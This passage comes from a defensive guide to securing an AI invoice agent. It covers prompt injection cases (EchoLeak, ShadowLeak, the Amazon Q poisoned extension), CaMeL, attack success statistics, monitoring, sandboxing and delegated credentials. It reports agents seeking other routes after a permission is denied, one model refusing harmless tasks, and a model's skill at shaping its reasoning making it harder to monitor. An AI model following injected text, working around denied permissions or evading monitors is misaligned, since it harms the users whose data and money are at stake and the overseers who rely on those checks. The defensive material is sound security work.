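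Filters also tend to do better in their designers' tests than against an adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that such attackers defeat most published filters. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) drew on 66 studies and found that limited testing against adaptive attackers was one of the main obstacles to comparing results.

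### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

The remaining approach is to accept that some injections will fool the model and limit what they can then do. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed a simple version called the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model sees only trusted instructions and decides which actions to take. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, builds on this pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025. Its privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program, in a restricted form of Python, before it has seen any untrusted data. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program. For the invoice agent, a simplified plan might look like this:

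```
email    = read_email(message_id)
invoice  = quarantined_model("Extract supplier, number, amount", email)
entry    = query_ledger(invoice.supplier, invoice.number)
supplier = read_supplier_record(invoice.supplier)

if entry.amount == invoice.amount:
    propose_payment(supplier.account, entry.amount)
else:
    alert_staff(message_id)
```

An injection in the email reaches only the quarantined model. It can make that model return the wrong supplier, number or amount, but it can't make the agent email the ledger to a stranger, because the program contains no such step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that only trusted information determines which sequences of tool calls are possible.

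By changing the extracted amount, attackers can still choose whether the agent proposes a payment or alerts staff. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The designer therefore has to make sure every branch is acceptable even when an attacker picks it.

An attacker can also corrupt the data that a correct plan uses. Suppose staff ask the agent to answer a supplier's question about a late payment. The plan is to query the ledger and then email the supplier. If the supplier's message makes the quarantined model extract a competitor's name, the agent will look up the competitor's account and email the details to the supplier. Every step is in the plan, so separating the two models doesn't prevent the leak.

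CaMeL addresses this by having its interpreter label each value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it), as described in *CaMeLoT* (2026). When the program combines values, the interpreter tracks what the result depends on. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a security policy. In the example, the competitor's account has only the competitor and the accounts staff as readers, so the interpreter refuses to send it to anyone else. A policy could also require every payment to use an account number from the company's own records, not from an email.

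Much of CaMeL's protection comes from these policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the policy checks switched off, and in one category of attack on the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 injections succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer ordinary tasks. The Frontier Model Forum accurately describes CaMeL's guarantees as deterministic, but they cover only what someone has written into the policy.

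The separation gives no protection when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document. In one test task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file could call any of them. *The LLMbda Calculus* compares four independently built systems and finds that their few remaining failures are of much the same kind, including a case in which the user asks the agent to make a payment that a document specifies. CaMeL's threat model excludes that case. A company running an invoice agent can't exclude it, because the agent's job is to pay what documents specify. The company has to break the request into narrower ones, such as "pay this invoice if the amount matches the ledger".

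### What the separation costs

An ordinary agent reads each result before choosing its next step. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns, and it can't adapt when a tool returns something unexpected.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialist agents. Protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The experiment used no security policies, so the loss comes from CaMeL's separation alone. Policies that reject legitimate tool calls would add to it.

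In a separate security test with 949 attacked tasks per model, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the remaining successes involved text passing from one agent to another, which is a cascade problem. The reduction varied widely between models. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, while for GPT-5.5 it was 0% even without CaMeL.

That zero is due more to the test's weak attacks than to GPT-5.5's resistance to them. The researchers built the test from AgentDojo, a 2024 collection of 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals that became a standard benchmark. Its attacks are now too weak to distinguish the best models. Claude Fable 5 also refused many of its harmless tasks, perhaps because the model associates features of the benchmark with attacks. AgentDojo is now mostly of historical interest, although researchers still use it to compare defences on weaker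 models.

*CapLite* (2026) compares five defences on small language models, including its own, which doesn't ask the model to write any part of its defence:

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | about 29% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | about 29% | 0 | 17,100 |

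An agent with no defence used 28,000 tokens per task, so CaMeL more than tripled token use. The CaMeL figure covers 13,935 attack attempts. In this comparison, the defences that allowed agents to complete more tasks also allowed more attacks to succeed. CapLite's result suggests that CaMeL's high token use comes from its particular design and that other ways of separating text from actions can avoid it. The drop in completed tasks looks harder to avoid.

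The approach is weaker for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents, using 1.88 times the usual number of tokens. Because the plan depends on what appears on the screen, an attacker who controls part of a page can influence which of the plan's allowed steps the agent takes. A fake cookie notice misled the agent even with additional checks in place. An invoice agent that reads email through a tool avoids this problem.

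### The rule against combining three properties

A company can also prevent data theft by never giving one agent all three parts of the "lethal trifecta": private data it can read, untrusted text in its input and a way to send information out. This rule needs no special interpreter, and it works even if the attacker controls the model completely.

For an email agent, the Frontier Model Forum suggests accepting messages only from trusted senders, narrowing the agent's access to the inbox, or sending only to approved recipients. None of these fully suits the invoice agent. It has to read messages from suppliers, whose accounts an attacker might control. It could be limited to emailing suppliers on record, but it could still send one approved supplier's data to another. CaMeL can distinguish between the suppliers because it labels each piece of data instead of applying one rule to the whole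 agent.

Splitting the work between an agent and ordinary code suits this task better. The agent reads emails and extracts the invoice number and amount, but has no access to the ledger. The code checks these fields and queries the ledger. The design fails if the agent can pass on free text, because that text could contain the attacker's instructions.

Teams that apply the rule have to look for every outbound channel. Copilot couldn't send emails, but it could send data out through images loaded in the chat window, which a quick review might have missed. Some developers now stop agents from automatically fetching any web address that isn't already publicly indexed, which blocks addresses that attackers invent to carry stolen data. Others offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent browses without the user's credentials and so has access to less private data. The Frontier Model Forum warns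 that restrictions like these make agents less useful, but gives no figures.

### How often injections succeed in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 contains some of the most detailed recent figures. Several tests used attacks from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. In the table, "safeguards" are additional classifiers outside the model.

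| Setting | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, 37 scenarios | Fixed attacks from competitions | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Mixed tasks, 37 scenarios | Fixed attacks from competitions | 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Adaptive, older version | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
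| Coding, 40 scenarios | Adaptive, stronger version | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Adaptive | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Attacks found on an older model | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0% |

Attack success rates against one model therefore range from 0.1% to 57%, depending on the setting and the attacker. A company should ask for the figure closest to its own use. For the invoice agent, that is the tool-use part of the mixed tasks, where no attack succeeded within 15 attempts. However, those attacks were fixed, and the coding results show that an adaptive attacker can succeed much more often. Anthropic considers the stronger coding attacker unrealistically powerful, because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used to test it.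 But an attacker who buys the same accounts product as the company could practise in a similar way.

Every successful attack behind the 57% figure went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A classifier meant to prevent misuse for hacking had sent that model about 64% of the requests in the test. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, since the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests. A threat model should record every model that might answer a request, including fallbacks.

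Gray Swan also ran the mixed tasks on other developers' models. Attacks on the most robust of these, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 attempts in 9.2% of cases, and for most of the models the rate was between 24% and 53%. These models may have had additional safeguards, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large.

Benchmark results also go out of date quickly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a July attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, on an earlier version of the same test. By September, when the reported results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the rate was 4.8%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took its title from a 0% success rate across 129 browser scenarios. In September's harder coding test, the attacker succeeded against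 Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios, even with safeguards.

Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Buyers have few figures from developers to compare. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had reported one injection test for GPT-5.5, which used known attacks in a single setting, and that Google had published none for Gemini 3.

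### What repetition does to a low success rate

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a success rate of about one in 2,000 per attempt. An accounts mailbox might receive 100 emails in a morning, so an attacker might be able to make 100 attempts in that time.

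Attempts are rarely independent in practice. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its screen, had a success rate of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Independent attempts at 17.8% would have reached 98% after only 20. This is probably because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and nearly all fail in others, so the average rate predicts neither. The formula is a useful warning about small percentages, but it can't forecast the result for a particular agent. An attacker who learns from failures may succeed more often than it predicts.

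A filter also helps less when an attacker can keep trying. In the harder coding test, Anthropic's safeguards cut successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters. Yet with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the safeguards. They would help a great deal against someone who sends one email and gives up, but very little against someone who has time and doesn't fear discovery.

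Detection can supply that fear. Suppose each failed attempt raises an alarm with probability d, and the company then blocks the attacker for good. The attacker wins only if a success comes before the first alarm, which has probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

even with unlimited attempts. If p is 1% and d is 10%, the result is about 9%. A detector that misses nine failed attacks in ten would thus bring the attacker's chance down from 63% to 9%. The calculation assumes that the company can recognise the same attacker behind a new email address, and that staff don't ignore the alarm because of too many false ones.

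### Detecting a changed goal

A defender can look for a hijack in the text the agent reads, in the model's reasoning and in the actions the agent tries to take. Anthropic's products use probes to inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In "auto mode", a classifier also blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. The browser tests in the table used this combination.

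Some developers also use a second model to check the agent's written reasoning for signs of an injection. This can catch an attack even when the agent's actions look harmless, but it depends on the written reasoning accurately reflecting how the agent decides what to do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, was among the best models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning contained. Anthropic considered this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

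Attackers can also tell the agent to hide their message's influence. In EchoLeak, Copilot followed an instruction to leave the attacker's email out of its answer, so the victim saw no sign that an outsider's message had influenced it. The harness should therefore keep its own list of every document that enters the model's input.

For a narrow task, the agent's outgoing actions are the clearest sign of hijacking. The harness can store the staff member's request where the model can't change it, and ordinary code can compare each tool call with that request. A request to process one supplier's invoice gives no reason to look up another supplier or write to an unknown address. The comparison works poorly for a request like "deal with my inbox", which could justify almost any action. In a CaMeL design, the plan lists the permitted calls, so staff can treat a refused call as a sign that either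 the data or the policy is wrong.

Monitoring also has to cover the computers where the agent runs. ShadowLeak, a flaw that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. A hidden instruction in an email could make the agent send inbox data to an attacker's website. The request came from the service's computers, so it might not appear in any log from the user's browser or the company's devices, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out. A company that uses a hosted agent needs access to the provider's logs, or it may never see such a leak.

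### What to discard after a hijack

A hijack can continue after staff delete the malicious email and let the agent carry on, because the model may have copied the attacker's aims into a summary, a plan or a note to itself that remains in its input. The attacker's text can also still influence what the model does next if staff tell it to ignore the email.

The safe course is to stop the session and discard everything that the attacker's text could have affected:

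- all input from the moment the text arrived, including the model's own reasoning and summaries
- tool calls that haven't run yet, such as payment proposals and draft emails
- anything the agent has since written to memory, where an injection can outlast the session
- messages to other agents, which may have to discard their own work in turn

Staff should keep the original request, the logs and a copy of the email as evidence, where the agent can't read them. They can then start a new session from the original request. The hijacked model shouldn't help decide what is safe to keep.

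With provenance labels like CaMeL's, staff can discard only the values that depend on the malicious email and keep the rest of the morning's work. Without labels, they have to discard everything produced after the malicious text entered the session, or the whole session if they don't know when that happened. They also need to find the original source. If the instruction was in a ledger description, the new session will read it again with the next query.

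## Tool abuse: harmful actions through permitted tools

Tool abuse is the harmful use of a tool that an agent is permitted to use. A hijacked agent does harm only when a tool carries out the model's request, and the agent usually has permission to use that tool. OWASP gives two examples. In one, an attacker manipulates a booking agent's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. In the other, an attacker gets a customer service agent to look up high-value customers' records and send them out through an automated email system.

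Ordinary access control would allow every call in both examples. It checks whether an account may use a function, and these accounts may book seats, read customer records and send email. The number 500 plays no part in the decision, and neither does the lookup that came just before the email. In effect, access control computes

allowed(identity, tool)

for each call separately. To catch these attacks, a defender needs something closer to

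allowed(identity, tool, arguments, task, history),

where the task is what the user asked for and the history is everything the agent has read and done in the session. Microsoft illustrates the importance of history with a token that lets an agent post messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. The token is harmless when the agent posts a meeting summary, but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

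### Four routes to harm

An agent can cause harm by calling a suitable tool with **bad arguments**, such as the wrong quantity, recipient or account number. This is the easiest kind of tool abuse to block, because ordinary code can check each argument against a limit or a list of allowed values.

In a **harmful chain**, tool calls that are each acceptable alone combine to do harm. In another of OWASP's examples, an office assistant searches a user's files for sensitive information and puts it in a calendar invitation to the attacker. A team that guarded only the email tool would miss this leak.

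**Generated code.** The agent writes a program and runs it. OWASP describes an attacker who manipulates a server management agent into writing configuration scripts with hidden commands that extract secrets and disable logging. Chen and colleagues point out that one shell command or code call can replace many clicks and keystrokes. Such calls are often easier to log, but each mistake has larger consequences, though a single click that confirms a deletion can also be dangerous.

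**Malicious or altered tools** can misuse an agent's proper requests. One example in MITRE's classification is an email tool that secretly copies every message to an outsider.

Agents can also misuse tools without an attacker. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that agents can respect their permissions and still do more than the user intended, and that they look for another way to proceed after someone denies a permission request. For example, an agent that can't delete a file with its file tool might do it with a shell command. Rules that restrict an action therefore have to cover every tool that can perform it, and the harness should end a session after repeated denials.

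### One tool call and its controls

Suppose someone in accounts asks the invoice agent to answer a supplier's question about an unpaid invoice. The agent queries the ledger, then requests permission to email the supplier with a statement of account attached. The request can go through six controls before the email is sent.

1. **Is the tool needed for this task?** Here it is. In a session that only checks invoices against the ledger, the harness shouldn't offer the email tool at all. OWASP recommends granting access to a tool only when a task requires it and withdrawing it immediately afterwards. Unneeded tools are a common problem in practice: OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for its latest list of risks in language model applications, which ranks excessive agency third.
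2. **Are the arguments within limits?** The harness checks that the email has one recipient and that the address is on record for this supplier. Microsoft's worked example uses a stricter rule, which refuses any email to someone outside the company. The invoice agent can't use that rule because all its suppliers are outside.
3. **Does the data's origin permit this destination?** The statement comes from the ledger, so every line in it must belong to the supplier who will receive it. Provenance labels like CaMeL's can enforce this. A narrower tool can too: if ordinary code builds the statement from a supplier number, the model never selects the ledger entries.
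4. **Is the action reversible?** The company can't take back an email once the supplier has it. The harness could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, so that staff can cancel a mistake during that time.
5. **Does a person have to approve it?** In this case, probably not. Although the action is irreversible, the earlier controls have fixed the recipient and the content. A first email to a new address would be a better use of a reviewer's time.
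6. **Does it run in a sandbox?** The tool that turns the statement into a PDF runs in an isolated container with no access to the ledger. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the PDF software, the attacker's code can't read other suppliers' records.

The order reduces the number of requests people have to review, because code settles most of them first. All six controls should also fail closed, which means the harness refuses the call if a check crashes or can't get the data it needs.

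### A policy check for payments

Payments deserve the strictest rules. A policy check for the invoice agent could run each time the model requests a payment proposal, before the harness passes the proposal on:

```
before propose_payment(supplier, invoice_number, account, amount):

    entry = ledger entry for this supplier and invoice_number

    if there is no entry, or someone has paid it:        refuse
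    if another proposal for this entry is waiting:       refuse
    if amount differs from entry.amount:                 refuse
    if amount is above 5,000 euros:                      refuse
    if account differs from the one in supplier memory:  refuse
    if today's proposals + amount exceed 20,000 euros:   ask a person
    otherwise:                                           allow

if any step fails or takes too long: refuse
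```

The daily total catches a series of proposals that each stay under the cap on single proposals. If the agent made proposals for 4,900 euros each, the fifth would bring the day's total to 24,500 euros, so it would go to a person. The code has to check the total and record the new proposal in a single step. Otherwise, two proposals that arrive together could both pass against the old total.

Suppose an attacker poses as a real supplier in an email and says that its bank account has changed. The agent accepts the change and proposes to pay a genuine invoice into the new account. However convincing the email is, the check blocks the payment because the account number doesn't match the one in supplier memory.

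The same email succeeds if the agent uses its permission to save the new account number to supplier memory before it proposes the payment. The check then compares the attacker's number with itself and allows the payment. The company can prevent this by having the check read account numbers from a register that only accounts staff can change. In general, a policy check is only as trustworthy as the data it compares against, so the agent shouldn't be able to write that data.

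Some fraud would still pass the check. If a real supplier bills for goods it never delivered and the ledger contains a matching entry, the bill satisfies every line.

### Measured results for policy checks

Rules that only cover single tool calls appear to fail to stop many attacks. Progent generates rules about tools and their arguments, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In *CapLite*'s comparison, far more attacks succeeded against Progent than against CaMeL, which also tracks where each value came from. However, agents completed more tasks with Progent.

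The two systems differ in other ways, so provenance tracking may not explain the whole gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* better isolates the effect of such checks by testing CaMeL with and without its policy checks. There too, the checks added security but reduced the number of tasks completed.

For a narrow job like the invoice agent's, the loss should be smaller than these tests suggest. Rules for a general benchmark have to cover many kinds of task, but the company knows which payments and emails its accounts department normally needs and can write rules that allow only those. This expectation hasn't been measured, so the company should test the agent on its own past invoices before relying on the rules.

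### Sandboxes and generated code

Argument limits don't work well for generated code, because the argument is a program, and no checker can determine what every possible program will do. A check could reject known dangerous commands, but an agent or an attacker can usually write the same operation another way. The defender therefore limits what the code can access.

OWASP recommends sandboxing the tool in a container with no access to sensitive resources or the wider network. The container should limit processor time and memory so that the tool can't exhaust the machine, and restrict system calls to reduce what the tool can request from the operating system. After each run, the harness should reset or destroy the container so that malicious code can't remain for the next task.

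These restrictions take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Every exception also needs care. In EchoLeak, a single approved domain was enough to let data out.

A single attack success rate is a poor measure of a sandbox, because how well the sandbox protects depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker can't delete the company's files from a container that has no access to them. But getting the invoice agent to pay a false invoice doesn't require escaping the sandbox, because the agent's ordinary tools send the payment proposal out. The sandbox is essential for an agent that writes code, but for the invoice agent it mostly protects against flaws in the software that opens attachments and creates documents.

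### How MCP makes tool descriptions an input

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard interface through which agents connect to tools. The tool's provider runs an MCP server, and the agent's harness contains an MCP client. A typical connection works like this:

1. The client requests a list of the server's tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in prose and the arguments it accepts.
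3. The harness adds this information to the model's input.
4. When the model requests a call, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server.
5. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the harness also adds to the model's input.

An agent can thus start using a tool that its developers didn't write and may never have inspected. Whoever controls the server also controls some of the text the model reads. Tool descriptions are especially useful to an attacker because they are in the input from the start of the session and the model relies on them to choose its actions. A filter that inspects only incoming emails would miss them. CaMeL's separation doesn't solve the problem either, since its privileged model has to read the descriptions to write a plan.

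A tool description can cause harm without containing any instructions. OWASP warns that a misleading or overly broad description can lead an agent to call a tool under false assumptions and leak data. For example, a tool described as one that "checks invoices for errors" might send every invoice to another company. The model would have followed the user's request, and a search for injected commands would find nothing.

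OWASP also warns that calls through MCP may bypass the screens where users normally give consent, so it recommends sandboxing them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* also describes AgentBound, which gives each MCP server a manifest, a declared list of permissions like a phone app's. An invoice-checking server whose manifest allows no network access couldn't pass invoices on, regardless of its description. This works only if the company can control where the server runs, because if the provider hosts it, the invoices have already left the company when the call arrives.

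### Signing, pinning and vetting: the Amazon Q case

Amazon Q is a coding agent available as an extension for the VS Code editor. In 2025, an attacker inserted a prompt into the extension's code repository that told the agent to wipe the user's system. Amazon unknowingly published the change in version 1.84.0. According to OWASP, the update affected thousands of developers before anyone caught it, but the prompt failed to run as intended. The case is therefore better evidence of how far a poisoned update can spread than of how much damage it would do.

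Signing the extension would probably not have helped. A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. The attacker's text was already in the extension when Amazon released it, so Amazon's signature would have been valid. Signing helps when someone replaces the file on its way to the user.

*Version pinning* means staying on a chosen version until someone decides to update. Developers who had pinned an earlier version would not have received the prompt. Pinning also delays security fixes, so a company needs a quick way to approve urgent updates. Pinning offers much less protection for a tool on someone else's MCP server, because the provider can change the code at any time. The harness can keep a fingerprint of each tool description and stop if the description changes, but this won't reveal a change in the tool's code.

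*Vetting* means inspecting a component before the agent can use it. OWASP advises teams to review changes to prompts as carefully as changes to code. A reviewer who compared the two Amazon Q versions would probably have noticed an instruction to wipe a computer. An extra recipient added to an email tool would be easier to miss.

The number of components makes vetting difficult. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability. If a company installed ten of these skills at random, the chance that at least one was vulnerable would be about 95% (1 − 0.74¹⁰). Most vulnerabilities are presumably mistakes, but attackers can exploit those too. Skills also contain written instructions for the model, which a code scan doesn't cover.

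Companies also need to know which components their agents use. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* describes an Agent Bill of Materials, an inventory of an agent's tools, models and other dependencies that updates as they change. After an incident like Amazon Q's, a company could use it to find every agent with the affected version. The inventory doesn't show whether a component is safe, so companies still need to vet components separately.

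### How well people review tool calls

Many agents ask a person to approve each risky call. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

Anthropic also ran a test in which it planted a dangerous command, disguised as a routine request, in testers' coding sessions. It then gave the same commands to the classifier in auto mode, which reviews tool calls in place of the user. Hyrax reports these results:

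| | Testers | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
| Block rate early in a session | About 17% | About the same throughout |
| Block rate after 50 or more requests | About 5% | About the same throughout |

The gap is too large to dismiss, even though a vendor was studying its own product and used the study to justify a new default setting. Testers may also take less care than people whose own files are at risk.

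Fatigue accounts for only part of the problem. The block rate fell by more than two-thirds as the number of requests grew, but even early in a session, testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. Sending fewer requests would therefore help, but people still wouldn't review them reliably unless the requests also changed.

One reason may be that the requests are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned off approval requests to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the request didn't make the action's effect clear, and some cases had both problems. For instance, a request to run a setup script shows only the script's name, but approving it authorises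 all the code inside. Since every report describes a failure, the sample can't show how often review prevents one.

An attacker can make this worse, as in OWASP's threat T10, by adding time pressure and complicated decisions until the reviewer approves requests without much thought. A company that adds an approver to the invoice agent should limit how many requests the agent can send in an hour. Once it reaches the limit, the agent should stop and wait, so that a flood of requests delays payments instead of getting them approved carelessly.

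### What can replace routine requests

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans, while enterprise customers still have to turn it on. Resilient Cyber reports that, in Anthropic's earlier figures, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of "overeager" ones, which go beyond what the user asked for. At those rates, a day with 1,000 harmless calls and six overeager ones would produce about four false alarms and one miss. Handling four false alarms is much less work than answering 1,006 approval requests, but the one miss could be serious if it involved a payment.

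Automated review does much worse on unclear cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in a stress test with 128 ambiguous scenarios, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Neither this test nor Anthropic's included an adaptive attacker, who could practise against the classifier. Anthropic said auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

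Anthropic also reports that team and enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This suggests that removing routine approvals makes agents more useful, but the most enthusiastic teams may have adopted auto mode first.

Another option is to let one approval cover several similar calls. Copilot CLI and Codex, two other coding agents, let users give permission for a whole session or longer. This saves time, but the permission may cover far more than the user intended. ConLeash, a system from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments. For example, permission to email one supplier could cover later emails to that supplier but to nobody else. ConLeash's user study had only 16 participants, too few to establish whether people make safer decisions with it.

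People may also review plans better than single commands. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. The difference suggests that people read plans before they answer, but it doesn't measure security, because a user may reject a plan for being inefficient rather than dangerous.

For the invoice agent, this suggests one daily list of the payments that the policy check couldn't approve or reject. Each line would show the supplier, the amount, the account and whether any of these differ from last time. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends also showing whether the user could undo the action. Ordinary code should fill in the list from the actual arguments. OWASP suggests AI-written summaries to help reviewers decide faster, but a hijacked model could write a reassuring summary of a fraudulent payment.

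A company can test such a design before relying on it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compares user-written rules with approval of each action and with automated review. It measures how many required actions the agent completes, how much overreach each method blocks, how many requests users receive and how much total time they spend. The company could plant a few false invoices among real ones and take the same four measurements.

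### The Agent Control Standard

All these checks need a point in the agent's software where they can intervene. Developers often build that point separately for each product, so a company with agents from several suppliers may have to write the same payment rule several times. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is meant to give every agent the same control points. Its creators, who include a co-founder of the security company Zenity, released it in May 2026. In September, OWASP announced that they had donated the standard to its generative AI security project.

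OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms provide "hooks" and how safety policies can use them while the agent runs. A hook is a point where the harness pauses and sends details of the next action to a separate program. OWASP wants companies to write controls once and use them across different agent frameworks.

The Agent Control Standard launch announcement lists hooks for receiving input, calling a tool, storing a memory, running code and starting another agent. A separate program, called a guardian agent, returns a verdict to allow, deny or modify the action before it takes effect. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) adds two more verdicts, to ask about an action or defer it. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, helped develop the standard and sells products that use it.

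OWASP's *Supported hooks*, part of its Agent Observability Standard, shows how this works for a tool call. After the model requests a call, the harness sends the tool's identifier, the arguments, session details and the agent's stated reason. If the verdict is "modify", the tool runs with the corrected arguments. Another hook covers the tool's result before the agent processes it, and others cover MCP messages in both directions. A policy shouldn't give much weight to the stated reason, because a hijacked model can invent a convincing one.

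The invoice agent's payment check would fit at the hook before a tool call. A rule at the memory hook could block any change to a supplier's bank account number, which would stop the attack that the payment check let through.

Each vendor decides how its guardian agent works, so the standard doesn't determine how good the verdicts are. A guardian that runs ordinary code is a policy check with fixed rules. One that uses a language model will make mistakes like any other classifier, and an attacker may be able to fool both the guardian and the agent it checks with the same text.

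The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is also at an early stage. Version 0.1 was a public preview, and its roadmap scheduled a sample guardian agent for version 1 and support for "deny" and "modify" within MCP itself for version 3. Until version 3, a company that wants to block MCP calls has to do so in its own harness.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a separate project with the same initials and a similar purpose. It defines eight points, from the agent's startup to its shutdown, where checks return a verdict of allow, warn, deny or escalate. Each check receives a snapshot of the session from the harness and keeps no record of its own. If the harness leaves an earlier ledger query out of the snapshot, the check can't enforce a rule against emailing ledger data outside the company.

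## Credential abuse: whose authority the agent acts with

Most checks on tool calls run in the agent's harness. The system at the other end, such as a ledger or mailbox, usually receives only a request and a credential, and it allows whatever the credential permits. Credential abuse means using a key, token or account beyond the purpose it was issued for. The abuser may be a thief, a hijacked agent or an agent that is only trying to finish its task.

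### Three ways to give an agent authority

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use the user's session. An agent working in an accounts clerk's browser can open everything the clerk can, including the payroll system if the clerk is signed in to it. In EchoLeak, for example, Copilot leaked data using the victim's permissions, as Sotiropoulos (2026) points out in *Agentic Security*. The logs record every action under the clerk's name, so if money goes missing, neither the clerk nor the company can prove whether the clerk or the agent sent the request.

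Many companies instead give the agent a shared service account, which belongs to no one person. In the starting design, the invoice agent connects to the ledger this way. The account needs enough rights for every task anyone might assign, so a hijacked agent working for a junior clerk can read records the clerk may not open. OWASP warns that such machine identities may lack the session-based oversight that people's logins receive. Replacing the password also interrupts every program that uses the account, so staff have a reason to put it off.

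In the third arrangement, the agent has its own identity but almost no permanent rights. For each task it receives a delegated token, which lets it act for a named person within stated limits.

| Arrangement | What a hijacked agent can reach | What the logs can prove |
|---|---|---|
| User's full session | Everything the user can open | That someone or something used the user's session |
| Shared service account | Everything any task might need, for any user | That a program with the account's password acted |
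| Own identity and delegated token | What the current token permits, plus any further tokens the agent can obtain | Which agent acted, and for whom |

Even the delegated token doesn't prove that the clerk wanted the action, because the agent's requests carry the same two names whether or not it has been hijacked. To check whether the clerk did, the company has to store the clerk's original request and put its reference number in the token.

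### How delegation works

OAuth is a family of standards that lets one program use another on a person's behalf without the person's password. Token Exchange, an OAuth extension published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2020, covers an agent swapping a person's token for a narrower one. For the invoice agent, the exchange could go as follows.

1. A clerk signs in and asks the agent to process an invoice. The company's identity server gives the harness a token that represents the clerk and works only at the identity server.
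2. The harness proves the agent's own identity, for example with a private key that never enters the model's input.
3. The harness requests a token for the task. It names the scope it needs and the audience, which is the one service that should accept the token.
4. The identity server compares the request with the clerk's rights and the agent's limits, then issues a token within both.
5. The harness attaches the token to the ledger query. The ledger checks the token's signature, audience, scope and expiry time, and logs both the clerk and the agent.
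6. The token expires, and any further work needs a new request.

The resulting token might contain this information:

```
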